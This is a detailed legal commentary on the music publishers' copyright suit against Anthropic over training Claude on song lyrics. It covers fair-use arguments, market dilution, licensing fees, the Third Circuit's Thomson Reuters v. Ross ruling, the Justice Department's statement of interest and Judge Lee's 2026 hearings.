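Suppose a fan asks Claude for the lyrics to "American Pie" and gets them. Anthropic copied the song during training, and the answer copied it again. The publishers treat the two copies as parts of one use, in which Anthropic took the lyrics so that Claude could supply them. On that view, training has the same purpose as a lyrics website, and if such a site loses customers to Claude, the loss weighs against fair use for the training as well as for the answer.

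Anthropic says the publishers wrongly treat two uses as one. Considered separately, training turns a huge body of text into a model that can do many things, and two judges in Lee's district have already found that transformative. Lee could follow them on training and rule separately on the fan's lyric. The company argues that the fan made that copy.

Whether training and output count as one use or two could decide the case. If they are one use, the evidence about lyrics in Claude's answers could make the training itself infringing. If they are two, Anthropic could lose on the answers and still train future models on lyrics without paying. The publishers quote testimony from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is against the law. That is a serious admission if training and output are a single use, but much less damaging if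 they are separate, because Amodei was talking about outputs.

Both sides rely on the same part of *Warhol*, which says that a court must analyse the specific use alleged to infringe. The publishers take this to mean the use of these songs rather than of all the text Anthropic collected. Anthropic takes it to mean the act of training, separate from the output Claude later produces. Lee could accept both readings and consider only the training of Claude on these 499 lyrics, not its answers.

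The outcome in *Warhol* helps Anthropic somewhat, because the Court judged a later commercial use apart from the copying that made it possible. It ruled only on the foundation's licence to the magazine and expressed no opinion on Warhol's creation of the silkscreens decades earlier.

The two rulings from June 2025 both approved the training, but they point in different directions on whether to judge each step separately. Alsup judged Anthropic's pirated library separately from its training. That cost the company dearly in Bartz, but it now wants a similar separation between training and Claude's answers. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by the training they were meant for, so the publishers can argue that training should be judged by the answers it leads to. The difficulty with this argument is that Meta's downloads led to little besides training, while most of what Claude writes has nothing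 to do with existing lyrics.

Memorisation makes it harder to separate training from output. According to Publishers Weekly (2026), four organisations of publishers and authors told Lee that copied works do not disappear into a model. They cited researchers at Stanford and Yale who found that models memorise texts and can reproduce them. If so, training on "American Pie" may leave something in Claude that works like a stored copy. Alsup assumed the same about books and still called the training transformative, but nobody in his case claimed that users had received the text. In Lee's case, the publishers say their investigators obtained exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs.

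Even if Lee treats training and the model's answers as separate uses, she can still consider the answers when she judges the training. She would have to consider how training affects the market for lyrics, and training may produce a model that recites them. Chhabria thought market harm would be easier to find with such a model. Separating the uses would therefore help Anthropic most on the first factor and less on the fourth.

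The publishers also cite the Delaware trial court's 2025 decision in *Ross*, which the Philadelphia appeals court was still reviewing when the publishers filed their motion. Ross had copied legal summaries to train a research tool that competed with the summaries' owner's tool, and the judge found that this use was not transformative. The comparison fits Claude's lyric-writing better than Claude as a whole, because Ross was building a product for one market.

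### Readers who go to Claude instead

The publishers' simplest claim of market harm is that Claude replaces licensed lyrics services. The publishers license lyrics to the aggregators LyricFind and Musixmatch, and to Genius, Spotify, Apple Music, Facebook and YouTube. The aggregators sublicense them to others, including Google's search engine. People use these services to look up a song's words, identify a song from a half-remembered line, or find a translation. The publishers say Claude has supplied their lyrics in response to all three kinds of request.

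The publishers also sell rights for samples, sheet music, karaoke and greeting cards, and say that Claude competes with those licences when it mixes their lyrics with other text. They don't have to prove they have already lost sales, because the fourth fair-use factor also covers what would happen if everyone copied as Anthropic did. They say that unlicensed AI systems that produce lyrics would destroy the business if they became widespread.

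Anthropic's experts found no sign that Claude had made people less interested in looking up lyrics online. They also rated Claude's current guardrails "extremely effective", according to PayAuthors. The first finding is useful, but overall interest in lyrics could hold steady even if Claude users looked them up less. It also doesn't show what a lyrics site would pay for a licence if every chatbot provided the lyrics for free. The guardrails finding applies to Claude today, while the publishers' claims include versions from before the lawsuit.

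This leaves unclear what conduct Lee should imagine becoming widespread. The harm is easy to see if many companies offer chatbots that recite lyrics, but hardly any readers would switch to chatbots for lyrics if the companies trained on them and then blocked the output. The publishers say Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, while Anthropic says it has long had guardrails and later strengthened them.

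The company's point that lyrics are free online is weaker than it sounds, because a licensed lyrics site may charge readers nothing and still pay the publishers. If readers move from that site to Claude, the publishers can lose money.

### Songs that copy nothing

The publishers' dilution claim covers new lyrics that Claude writes. Their main example is the royalty pool that services such as Spotify divide among rights owners by their share of plays, an example the Copyright Office had also described.

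If a streaming service has $100 million to share in a month and a publisher's songs get a tenth of the plays, the publisher's share is $10 million, ignoring what goes to record companies and others. If AI songs then take 3% of all plays and nothing else changes, the publisher's share falls to $9.7 million. The publisher would lose that $300,000 even if no listener ever asked Claude for one of its lyrics.

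The size of that loss in practice is much less clear. RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), which the record companies' trade association filed with seven other music groups, relies heavily on how fast AI music is growing. The streaming service Deezer was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by November 2025, 34% of everything delivered to it. But Deezer reported in October 2026 that AI tracks made up only 1–3% of streams, even though they were more than half of uploads on peak days.

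RIAA also cites a December 2024 forecast that generative AI could cut creators' revenues by 24% within two years. The forecast, from CISAC, an international body for the societies that collect creators' royalties, is weak evidence of what has happened since.

Anthropic's best evidence comes from Universal, one of the companies suing it. In March 2026, the month the publishers asked for judgment, Universal told investors it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. Complete Music Update says Universal hurt its own case with this statement. Anthropic repeated the point in September, adding that Universal had publicly said generative AI was not causing competitive harm to music publishing.

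The statement does not defeat the claim. "Material" in an investor call means large enough to matter to a company of Universal's size, and the fourth factor also covers harm to a potential market. Concord and ABKCO also did not make the statement. But it is hard to see how the publishers can now argue that nobody could reasonably doubt serious dilution, which is roughly what they must show to win this point without a trial. In their motion, they say AI songs are already reducing their streaming revenue.

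The amount of AI music is also not a direct measure of Claude's output, because Claude writes words and does not sing. Products such as Suno use text models to write lyrics for the songs they generate, but that does not show how many of those lyrics came from Claude. CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice say the publishers point to at least one popular song made with Claude, with tens of thousands of views on YouTube. The publishers can reply that Lee must consider what would happen if every developer trained on lyrics as Anthropic did. That argument makes Claude's own share less important, but the publishers still have to show that copying their lyrics added to the harm from AI music.

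They also quote interviews that Anthropic conducted using Claude, in which creative professionals worried about "streaming platform saturation". The interviews show that people who use Claude fear dilution, but they don't show that it has happened.

### Does competition count as harm?

Anthropic says none of this evidence matters, because fair use is concerned with "substitution, not competition". In its view, a new song that copies nothing is competition, and copyright has never protected songwriters from competition. The publishers take the word *substitution* from the same *Warhol* opinion and say that a machine-written song substitutes for the human-written song it replaces on a playlist.

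EFF gives three reasons to side with Anthropic. First, Anthropic used the lyrics to build Claude, and what other people later do with Claude is not part of that use. Second, copyright protects a writer's words but not a style, theme or idea, so losing listeners to a song in a similar style is not a loss the law recognises. Third, Congress, not a judge, should decide whether a new technology needs new rules.

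The first reason is the weakest, because Claude writes the lyrics on Anthropic's computers and Anthropic sells Claude partly on its ability to write. The second is harder to answer. EFF supports it with the Google Books case, where the appeals court accepted that a snippet might give a reader the one fact they wanted and so lose the author a sale. The court did not count that loss, because copyright does not protect facts.

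RIAA answers by distinguishing what Anthropic copied from what Claude produces. A songwriter may not own a style but does own the lyrics, and Anthropic copied each song's lyrics in full. The music groups say that the new songs could not exist without that copying, so any harm the songs cause comes from copying protected words. Google Books also copied whole works, but it did not use them to write new books.

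CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice give the hypothetical example of a children's book about a trip to the zoo that no AI company ever trained on. If people used AI to write other popular children's books on similar topics, the zoo book's author would lose as many sales as an author whose book was in the training data. The groups argue that a theory of harm that applies equally to both authors must be wrong.

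This shows that much of the harm may come from AI in general and not from copying any one book, but it damages the dilution theory less than the groups suggest. An author whose book nobody copied has no copyright claim, so a judge would never reach fair use. Only an author whose book was copied can sue, and she still has to show how much the copying added to the harm, as Chhabria had said.

The two sides also disagree about *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 Supreme Court case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Court said that a parody might kill demand for the original without causing any harm that copyright recognises. The technology groups take this to mean that some market losses do not count. RIAA replies that a parody hurts a song by mocking it, while Claude's lyrics don't comment on anyone's song. That reply fits the facts of *Campbell* but does less to answer *Sony v. Connectix*,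 a 2000 Ninth Circuit decision that binds Lee. Connectix had copied Sony's code to make software that competed with the PlayStation, and the court accepted that Sony might lose money to a legitimate competitor. The music groups' best answer is the one they give for the *Sega* case, that the copier wanted the code's functions and not anything expressive in it.

Legal scholars have also attacked dilution. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists a brief for Anthropic from a group of copyright law professors, and the site's author discloses taking part in it. RIAA responds to two articles by professors Matthew Sag and Edward Lee, who want market harm to count only when it comes from outputs that resemble the plaintiff's work. It says both articles wrongly assume that training takes nothing expressive from a text. Chhabria had rejected the same assumption when he described word choice and word order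 as expression.

CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice also make a free-speech argument. The Supreme Court has said that copyright's built-in limits usually protect speech well enough, but a change to its "traditional contours" may need closer review under the First Amendment. The three groups say the dilution theory is such a change because it treats lawful new songs as a harm. The publishers are not asking Lee to ban anyone's song, but if the theory made training on lyrics illegal, people might lose a tool they use to write.

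### Is a claim to lost licence fees circular?

Finally, the publishers claim that they lost the fees Anthropic could have paid to train on their lyrics. They have licensed works for training to two AI music companies, Udio and Klay Vision, and they say in their motion that copyright owners have signed hundreds of deals with AI developers. They cite *VHT v. Zillow*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit case in which licences for a handful of works were enough to show that a market was more than hypothetical.

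The RIAA lists more licensing deals. Universal and Warner have signed with Stability AI as well as Udio, and the publisher Kobalt has licensed its catalogue to ElevenLabs. For lyrics, Musixmatch has AI licences from the publishing arms of Universal, Sony and Warner. Outside music, OpenAI has deals with the Associated Press, *Time* and *The Atlantic*, and Publishers Weekly lists book publishers that have signed AI licences, such as HarperCollins with Microsoft. Lee refused the injunction in March 2025 partly because the publishers had given her no specifics about lost deals. They now have some specifics, though a deal with a music generator does not show what the developer of a general chatbot would pay for lyrics.

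Anthropic says the publishers cannot claim the market for licensing lyrics as AI training data. EFF raises the same objection that Chhabria accepted, that counting lost license fees as harm is circular. Every copyright owner could have charged the defendant for permission, so every owner would have proof of harm from the start.

RIAA answers that counting lost fees is not circular when the market is real. It relies on decisions from the federal appeals court in New York, which counts lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In a 1994 case, scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles. Publishers had recently begun to license photocopying, and the court counted the fees that Texaco had not paid. The music groups say the cases that AI companies cite involved markets that hardly existed, such as one for short pieces of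 songs in a school choir's arrangements.

An existing market is better evidence than an imagined one, but it doesn't fully resolve the circularity. AI companies may be paying for licences because they don't know whether the law requires them. EFF makes this point when it describes licences as a way for large companies to avoid threatened lawsuits. If Lee rules that training is fair use, some of that market could disappear, which would show that those deals reflected legal risk. Companies are probably also paying for things a fair-use ruling would not provide, such as clean files or recordings that are not on the open web. Those sales could continue even if Anthropic won.

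The opposite argument is also circular. When Chhabria refused to count lost fees, he relied on the choir case, the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Tresóna v. Burbank High School*. That decision excludes fees only when the use is transformative, so a judge has to decide that training is transformative before ignoring them. RIAA is right that Anthropic cannot simply assume this. The Texaco decision is consistent with this rule, because the court there had found nothing transformative in the photocopying.

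The weight of the licensing evidence depends mostly on how Lee decides the first factor. If she finds that training on lyrics is not transformative, the Udio and Klay deals become strong evidence against Anthropic. The outcome is less clear if she finds it only somewhat transformative, which is possible because *Warhol* made transformation a matter of degree. The publishers can cite *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), which concerned a service that let clients search and watch recorded television. The New York court found the service somewhat transformative but still counted Fox's lost licensing revenue against it. Lee must follow *Tresóna* but not *TVEyes*.

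The two sides also disagree about whether paying for everything is possible. EFF says that Common Crawl, the web collection used in at least 64% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023, holds more than 9.5 petabytes of data. It argues that nobody could trace and pay every owner, and that only the richest companies could try. RIAA replies that difficulty in licensing some works is no reason to take all of them for free, and that Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion, can afford to pay. On lyrics, the music groups have the stronger argument, because a few publishers control the rights to millions of songs and already license them in bulk. EFF's concern applies much better to the rest of the web, where a page's author may be unknown and there may be nobody to ask for a licence.

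## September 2026: the first appeals court ruling on AI training

On 29 September 2026, about three weeks before Lee heard argument, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled that fair use did not excuse a small company's copying to train a legal search tool. It was the first US appeals court ruling on AI training, as Brinsa notes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), a detailed commentary on the decision. The Third Circuit covers only Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, so Lee does not have to follow the ruling, and the search tool had little in common with Claude. But both sides in the lyrics case can use the court's reasoning, which they did not have when they wrote their main briefs.

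### 25,000 memos

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence so that lawyers could ask a question in plain English and get back the relevant passages from judges' opinions. Anyone may copy those opinions, and Ross had about ten million of them. Its main rival was Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, each linked to the passage it summarises.

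Ross trained its program to match legal questions with passages that answer them, as Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves describes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). A contractor, LegalEase Solutions, wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. Its writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. For example, a headnote saying that a landlord must give notice before entering a flat could become a question about whether the landlord must do so. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Ross also benefited from the judgement of Westlaw's editors about which passage mattered.

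Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original opinions. For 2,243 of them, he found the memo's question so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. In 2025 he held that Ross had infringed copyright in those 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse it, and the Third Circuit later agreed.

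### What the training was for

Ross's best argument was that its customers never saw a headnote. Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross used them only to train its program, which then showed lawyers text from public court opinions. The judges, as quoted by Brinsa, accepted that this "arguably" made a slight difference, but they looked at the finished product, which helps researchers find the law, as Westlaw's headnotes do. They called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

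Ross had made this conclusion easier to reach. At the June hearing, its lawyer conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

Ross also relied on Google Books and on software cases, including *Sega* and *Google v. Oracle*. The court replied that Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading the books and could even lead people to buy them, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw. In the software cases, programmers had to copy code to get at functional parts that copyright does not protect. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Ross used the headnotes because that was quicker, though it could have written its questions from the ten million opinions it already had.

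In April, the same court had concluded that another company, UpCodes, was probably making fair use of building standards that lawmakers had written into building codes, even though it republished them word for word. UpCodes' purpose was to tell people what the law is, and, as Sterne Kessler points out, the owner of the standards had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking over its market. Ross, unlike UpCodes, hid the copied text from its users and still lost, so the Third Circuit evidently cares more about why a company copies than about whether customers see the result.

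### Facts, fractions and good faith

The second factor, the nature of the work, slightly favoured Ross because headnotes are published and mostly factual.

On the third factor, Ross said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That would be about 22,400, so the figure apparently covers all the headnotes behind the memos, not just the 2,243 that Bibas ruled on. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed, since the opinions were free and its purpose was not transformative. Bibas had found that this factor favored Ross, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. Alsup and Chhabria had also been more lenient about the amount copied.

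In a footnote, the court said that if good faith still matters in fair use, Ross's conduct counted against it. After learning that it would break Westlaw's terms, Ross tried to access the service with the login of a law firm that had invested in Ross. One employee posed as a lawyer in solo practice, and another used a student account without admitting to working for a competitor.

### Two markets

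Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and set its prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped the tool would be a substitute, and some law firms did switch. This is ordinary market substitution, and it probably would have been enough for Thomson Reuters to win the fourth factor.

But the court also found that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly ..." (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). Thomson Reuters was already training its own AI products on the headnotes, which showed that they were useful for training. The court added that a lack of licences to outside companies did not prove there was no market. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, as it told the court in an argument that Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* summarises.

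Copyright lets an owner keep a work for its own use, so a market may be harmed even if the owner refuses to sell in it. The harder problem is the circularity that led Chhabria to reject lost training fees. The Third Circuit had less reason to worry about circularity because it had already found Ross's use barely transformative. Under *Tresóna*, Lee could count the music publishers' lost fees only if she first found that training on lyrics was not transformative.

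When Montgomery-Reeves summarises the decision at the start of her opinion, she relies on Ross's ambition to be "a direct competitor" and on its "highly similar purpose", and does not mention licences. Mills therefore goes too far in reading the ruling as a general rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

### From headnotes to lyrics

Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed in her opinion that Ross's tool created no new expression. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026), written before the ruling, listed three differences between Ross and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's AI was not generative, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with the company it copied from.

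The ruling is more useful to the music publishers because headnotes involve little creativity. Thomson Reuters won with summaries of the law that editors wrote to strict guidelines, and song lyrics have a much stronger claim to copyright protection.

Claude competes less directly with lyrics sites than Ross did with Westlaw, which helps Anthropic. A law firm that moved to Ross could cancel its Westlaw subscription, because Ross did the same job. Claude doesn't replace a lyrics site in quite that sense, since looking up songs is a tiny part of what people do with it. The publishers can argue that Claude competes with licensed lyrics services whenever it answers a request for a song, but they have no equivalent of Ross's advertisements.

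Ross's tool generated no text, which could help either side. Anthropic can argue that a model that writes code and letters has a new purpose that a search tool lacks, as both California judges found in June 2025. The publishers can reply that Ross lost even though it never showed customers any headnotes. Anthropic's position looks worse than Ross's on that point, because the publishers allege that Claude has given their lyrics to users.

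The court's method also bears on whether training and output are one use or two. The judges asked what Ross was training its program to do. Anthropic wants Lee to treat training instead as a separate technical step with its own purpose. If Lee asks the judges' question about Claude, the publishers will say it supplies lyrics and Anthropic will say it does thousands of things. The Third Circuit did not have to choose between a narrow and a broad description, because Ross's product had only one function.

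The remark about ease and necessity may be the part the publishers can use most directly. It supports their point that Anthropic could have left lyrics out, since they can now argue that the company kept them only because filtering them out was inconvenient. Anthropic's best reply is that Ross had a free source that could do the same job, whereas no free collection offers the enormous variety of writing a model needs. This is a good argument for copying the web as a whole, but a weaker one for copying modern lyrics.

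The court's treatment of the 0.08% figure also suggests that small fractions will not save Anthropic's fair-use defense. Ross measured its copying against everything Westlaw owned, while Anthropic measures the lyrics against everything it collected. But a song is a complete work, just as a headnote is, and either company could make its copying look small by choosing a large enough total.

The ruling gives Lee almost no guidance on the output claim. Ross's tool returned passages from judicial opinions, which copyright doesn't protect, so the judges had no reason to consider whether a company or its user makes the copy when an AI system produces protected text.

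### Should generative AI companies worry?

Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the ruling's reach in other AI suits almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the ruling has broad reach. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) expresses this view.

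The opinion gives generative AI companies some reasons to worry. The court accepted that training data can have its own market, rejected the argument that copying is excused if users never see the copies, and limited the software cases to copying needed to reach functional material. None of that reasoning depends on whether the product writes text. But the result depended heavily on Ross's wish to replace Westlaw, and the court did not consider a model with many uses. The ruling most threatens companies that train a specialised product on a rival's work to win the rival's customers. A general chatbot is further from those facts, even if some of its answers compete with the works it learned from.

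Authors Alliance, a non-profit that favours wide access to knowledge, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got "merger" wrong and did a disservice to fair use. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect an expression when there are only one or very few ways to state the idea behind it, because protecting the expression would give someone a monopoly on the idea.

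The facts partly support this objection. Westlaw's editors have to state a point of law accurately, in no more than 800 characters where possible, and they generally follow the court's language, which leaves little room for originality. But Bibas had picked out the 2,243 headnotes partly because they differed so much from the related text in the opinions, which suggests that the editors had a real choice of words. The Third Circuit also left open whether copyright would protect a headnote that repeats a court's words exactly. Whoever is right, merger hardly matters for lyrics, because there are many ways to write a song about surviving a break-up.

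The complaint about fair use is more relevant to Lee's ruling. If a court describes a product's purpose broadly enough, almost any new tool can seem to serve the same purpose as an old one. Ross's tool was different in that users could ask questions in ordinary language instead of working with keywords. But it was a better way to do the same job, and Ross had said so in its advertising.

### The Justice Department takes a side

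While the Third Circuit was deciding the case, Ross drew its attention to a US Department of Justice statement on AI training. Sag's *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* reports that the department filed the statement on 1 September in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a large group of copyright suits against OpenAI. This kind of filing, called a statement of interest, lets the government give its view in a case it is not a party to, but it does not bind the judge.

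The department argued that training large language models on copyrighted works is highly transformative and should generally be fair use. It wanted courts to judge training separately from any infringing text a model later produces, which is also Anthropic's position. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the department called market dilution a "deeply flawed" theory because the supposed harm comes from works that don't infringe copyright. Sag, one of the law professors whose work RIAA criticised in the lyrics case, thought the department was mostly right.

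Much of the statement is about policy. The department said the country has a strong interest in a competitive AI industry and that AI will be critical to national security. It warned that "paid licensing" would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage" (Albanese, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief Urging Court*, 2026). Ross had made a similar argument in March, citing Anthropic's filings against the Defense Department to argue that fair use for training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026).

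These are better reasons for Congress to change the law than for a judge to find a particular company's copying fair. Paying for lyrics would raise an AI company's costs, but so does paying for chips and engineers. The federal government is also divided. The Copyright Office took the opposite view of dilution in May 2025, and Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the Justice Department's filing surprised key agencies.

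Thomson Reuters told the Third Circuit on 10 September that the Justice Department's statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The objection was reasonable, because the department was writing about large language models and Ross had built a search tool. The department's criticism of the dilution theory was also irrelevant, because Thomson Reuters was complaining about customers who had switched. The statement fits Anthropic's case much better, especially where it separates training from outputs, but Lee, like Stein, is free to disagree with it.

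### Ross asks for another hearing

A panel of three judges decided the appeal, and Ross wants all the court's active judges to rehear it, known as rehearing en banc. On 7 October, Ross asked for an extension until 3 November to file its petition, and Thomson Reuters did not object, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Ross then argued in the petition that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports. Appeals courts seldom grant such petitions. If this one did, it would normally set aside the panel's ruling while the full court reconsidered the case, and the music publishers would lose their only appellate decision against AI training.

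Ross has also said it intends to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). The justices choose which cases to hear and might wait for one about a generative model. If they took Ross's case, their decision would bind Lee and the Ninth Circuit but would probably come too late for her first ruling on the lyrics.

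## October 2026: the hearings, and why the ruling was said to matter beyond the case

Judge Lee heard both sides' requests for summary judgment at an all-day hearing in San Jose on 21 October 2026, three weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling in *Ross*. She appeared open to Anthropic's argument that training Claude on lyrics is fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing on 30 October, she called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery". She had not ruled on fair use by early December.

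### Nearly 120,000 requests for lyrics

The publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, and argued that AI-generated material could crowd the market. The figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026), which relies partly on Reuters. "Synthetic" seems to mean newly written, so the figure is evidence about market dilution rather than about whether Claude recites existing songs.

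That is roughly 650 requests a day. The figure helps the publishers with the first of Chhabria's unanswered questions, because they can say that people already use Claude itself to write lyrics. But someone who wants a funny verse for a birthday party was probably never going to license a song, and a more serious lyric costs the publishers money only if somebody releases it and listeners play it instead of the publishers' songs.

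Lee asked the publishers to explain how Claude's ability to write lyrics supports their claim that demand for their songs is under threat. A good answer would show that songs with lyrics by Claude are earning royalties, or that advertisers who once paid for jingles now get them from a chatbot. In March the publishers had claimed that AI-generated songs were even topping the Billboard charts, as The News International noted. A chart hit is better evidence of competition than a large number of requests, but it helps the case against Anthropic mainly if a language model wrote the lyrics.

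Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, argued that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model. This argument may fall short because Anthropic has to prove fair use. Its experts' finding about interest in looking up lyrics online does not show whether AI-generated songs are taking income from songwriters.

Lee also said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use. She presumably meant text that blends lines from existing songs with other material. The publishers say such text competes with the licences they sell. If she thinks Claude may sometimes borrow lines, she seems unlikely to rule against the training just because Claude can write songs that borrow none. The remark doesn't help Anthropic with answers that repeat a whole song word for word.

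### Which outputs are in the case?

Lee was less patient on 30 October. She spoke of an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of AI output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had raised a similar problem on 21 October, when she asked how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case. Claude might recite "American Pie", use a few of its lines in another text, or write a new song about the early days of rock and roll. The purpose and market harm could differ each time, so Lee needs to know which of these outputs she is judging.

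Anthropic may have a reason to avoid the question. It wants Lee to judge training separately from anything Claude later writes, which would make the categories much less important. But Mehta also argued that training is transformative and leads to new content, and that argument depends on what Claude writes. A judge could well find it evasive for Anthropic to rely on Claude's original lyrics while setting aside the copied ones. The publishers also have a difficulty, because they count every kind of output as harm, including songs that copy nothing.

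Neither hearing is a good guide to the ruling. Judges often press hardest on the side they expect to favour, to test whether its argument would survive an appeal, and a remark about one kind of lyric may never reach the written opinion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Spar Over AI's Lyrical Intentions* (2024) reported that Lee questioned the lawyers about fair use and the proposed injunction during a four-hour hearing in November 2024. Four months later, she refused the injunction without deciding fair use.

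If Lee takes four months again, she will rule around the end of February 2027. She could easily take longer, since she now has two competing requests for judgment and years of evidence to go through.

### The second suit loses some of its claims

On 4 November Lee dismissed claims in the publishers' second suit against Anthropic but let them amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The publishers filed that suit on 28 January 2026, also naming Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Benjamin Mann as defendants. It includes a piracy claim that they had been unable to add to the lyrics case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). The publishers say Anthropic used BitTorrent to download pirated copies of their lyrics. They also accuse it of copying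 sheet music and songbooks on a huge scale, and in August they called the company's objections "thin challenges", according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*.

The suit covers 20,517 works, and the publishers want $3 billion. That is close to the legal maximum, which at $150,000 a work would be about $3.08 billion.

Law360's description of the dismissal could suggest that the whole suit fell, but the defendants had not asked for that. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) describes two narrower requests, which probably show why Lee ruled as she did:

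- Anthropic attacked the part of the direct infringement claim that concerns Claude's outputs, because the complaint gave no example of Claude reproducing any of the 20,517 works. It also attacked the copyright-information claim.
- Amodei attacked the direct infringement claim against him, which concerns torrenting. He said the complaint "asserts zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself."

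The publishers replied that a chief executive is directly liable when he authorises or directs the copying. They alleged that Amodei had told employees to torrent from LibGen and a second pirate library. Anthropic did not ask Lee to dismiss the torrenting claim against the company, and Amodei did not challenge the claim that he contributed to infringement by others. Both claims therefore probably survive. They may be the most dangerous, since Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle with book authors over pirated files.

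If Lee accepted the defendants' arguments, the publishers need examples of Claude reciting songs from the new list and facts about what Amodei ordered. The examples may be hard to get now that Anthropic has strengthened its guardrails. But the publishers have recovered from a dismissal before, when they rewrote their secondary infringement claims in the lyrics case, as Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025) reported.

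The dismissal tells other AI companies little about fair use, because neither request depended on that defence.

### Who says the decision will matter elsewhere?

The claim that Lee's ruling will affect dozens of other suits comes mostly from reporters. On the day of the October hearing, The News International wrote that her decision "will likely influence dozens of lawsuits" by authors, news outlets and visual artists. Reuters' *Anthropic seeks pivotal court win in music publisher lawsuit over AI training* (2026) said in April that Anthropic's request raised "the key question for a wave of high-stakes copyright cases", which is whether companies may copy millions of works without permission to train AI. The reporters' reason is that the other suits raise the same question, which makes influence possible but doesn't show that other judges will agree with her.

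A better reason, given by the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, is that so few judges have ruled. Its *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026) counted more than 80 suits in February and said another fair-use decision would be in the interest of everyone involved. A month later, its *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) called the lyrics case the only one likely to produce such a ruling in 2026. The site's author is not neutral, having joined a brief for Anthropic, but anyone can check the court calendars. The Third Circuit has since issued a decision, though not about a generative model.

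Outside organisations also seem to expect wider consequences. Six groups of them filed briefs in the lyrics case, two for the publishers and four for Anthropic, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, supported the publishers even though the case is about song lyrics. It is also suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in what Lee says about training.

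### Persuading other judges

Other judges will hear about Lee's ruling almost immediately, because lawyers can send a helpful new decision to the judge in a pending case. Anthropic did this with *Doe v. GitHub*, in which the Ninth Circuit on September 16 upheld the dismissal of claims that an AI coding model had removed copyright management information. Anthropic sent Lee the decision the next day to support its challenge to the music publishers' copyright-information claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

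However, Lee must follow Ninth Circuit precedent, and her decisions aren't binding on other judges. The disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria suggests that trial judges in AI cases defer little to one another.

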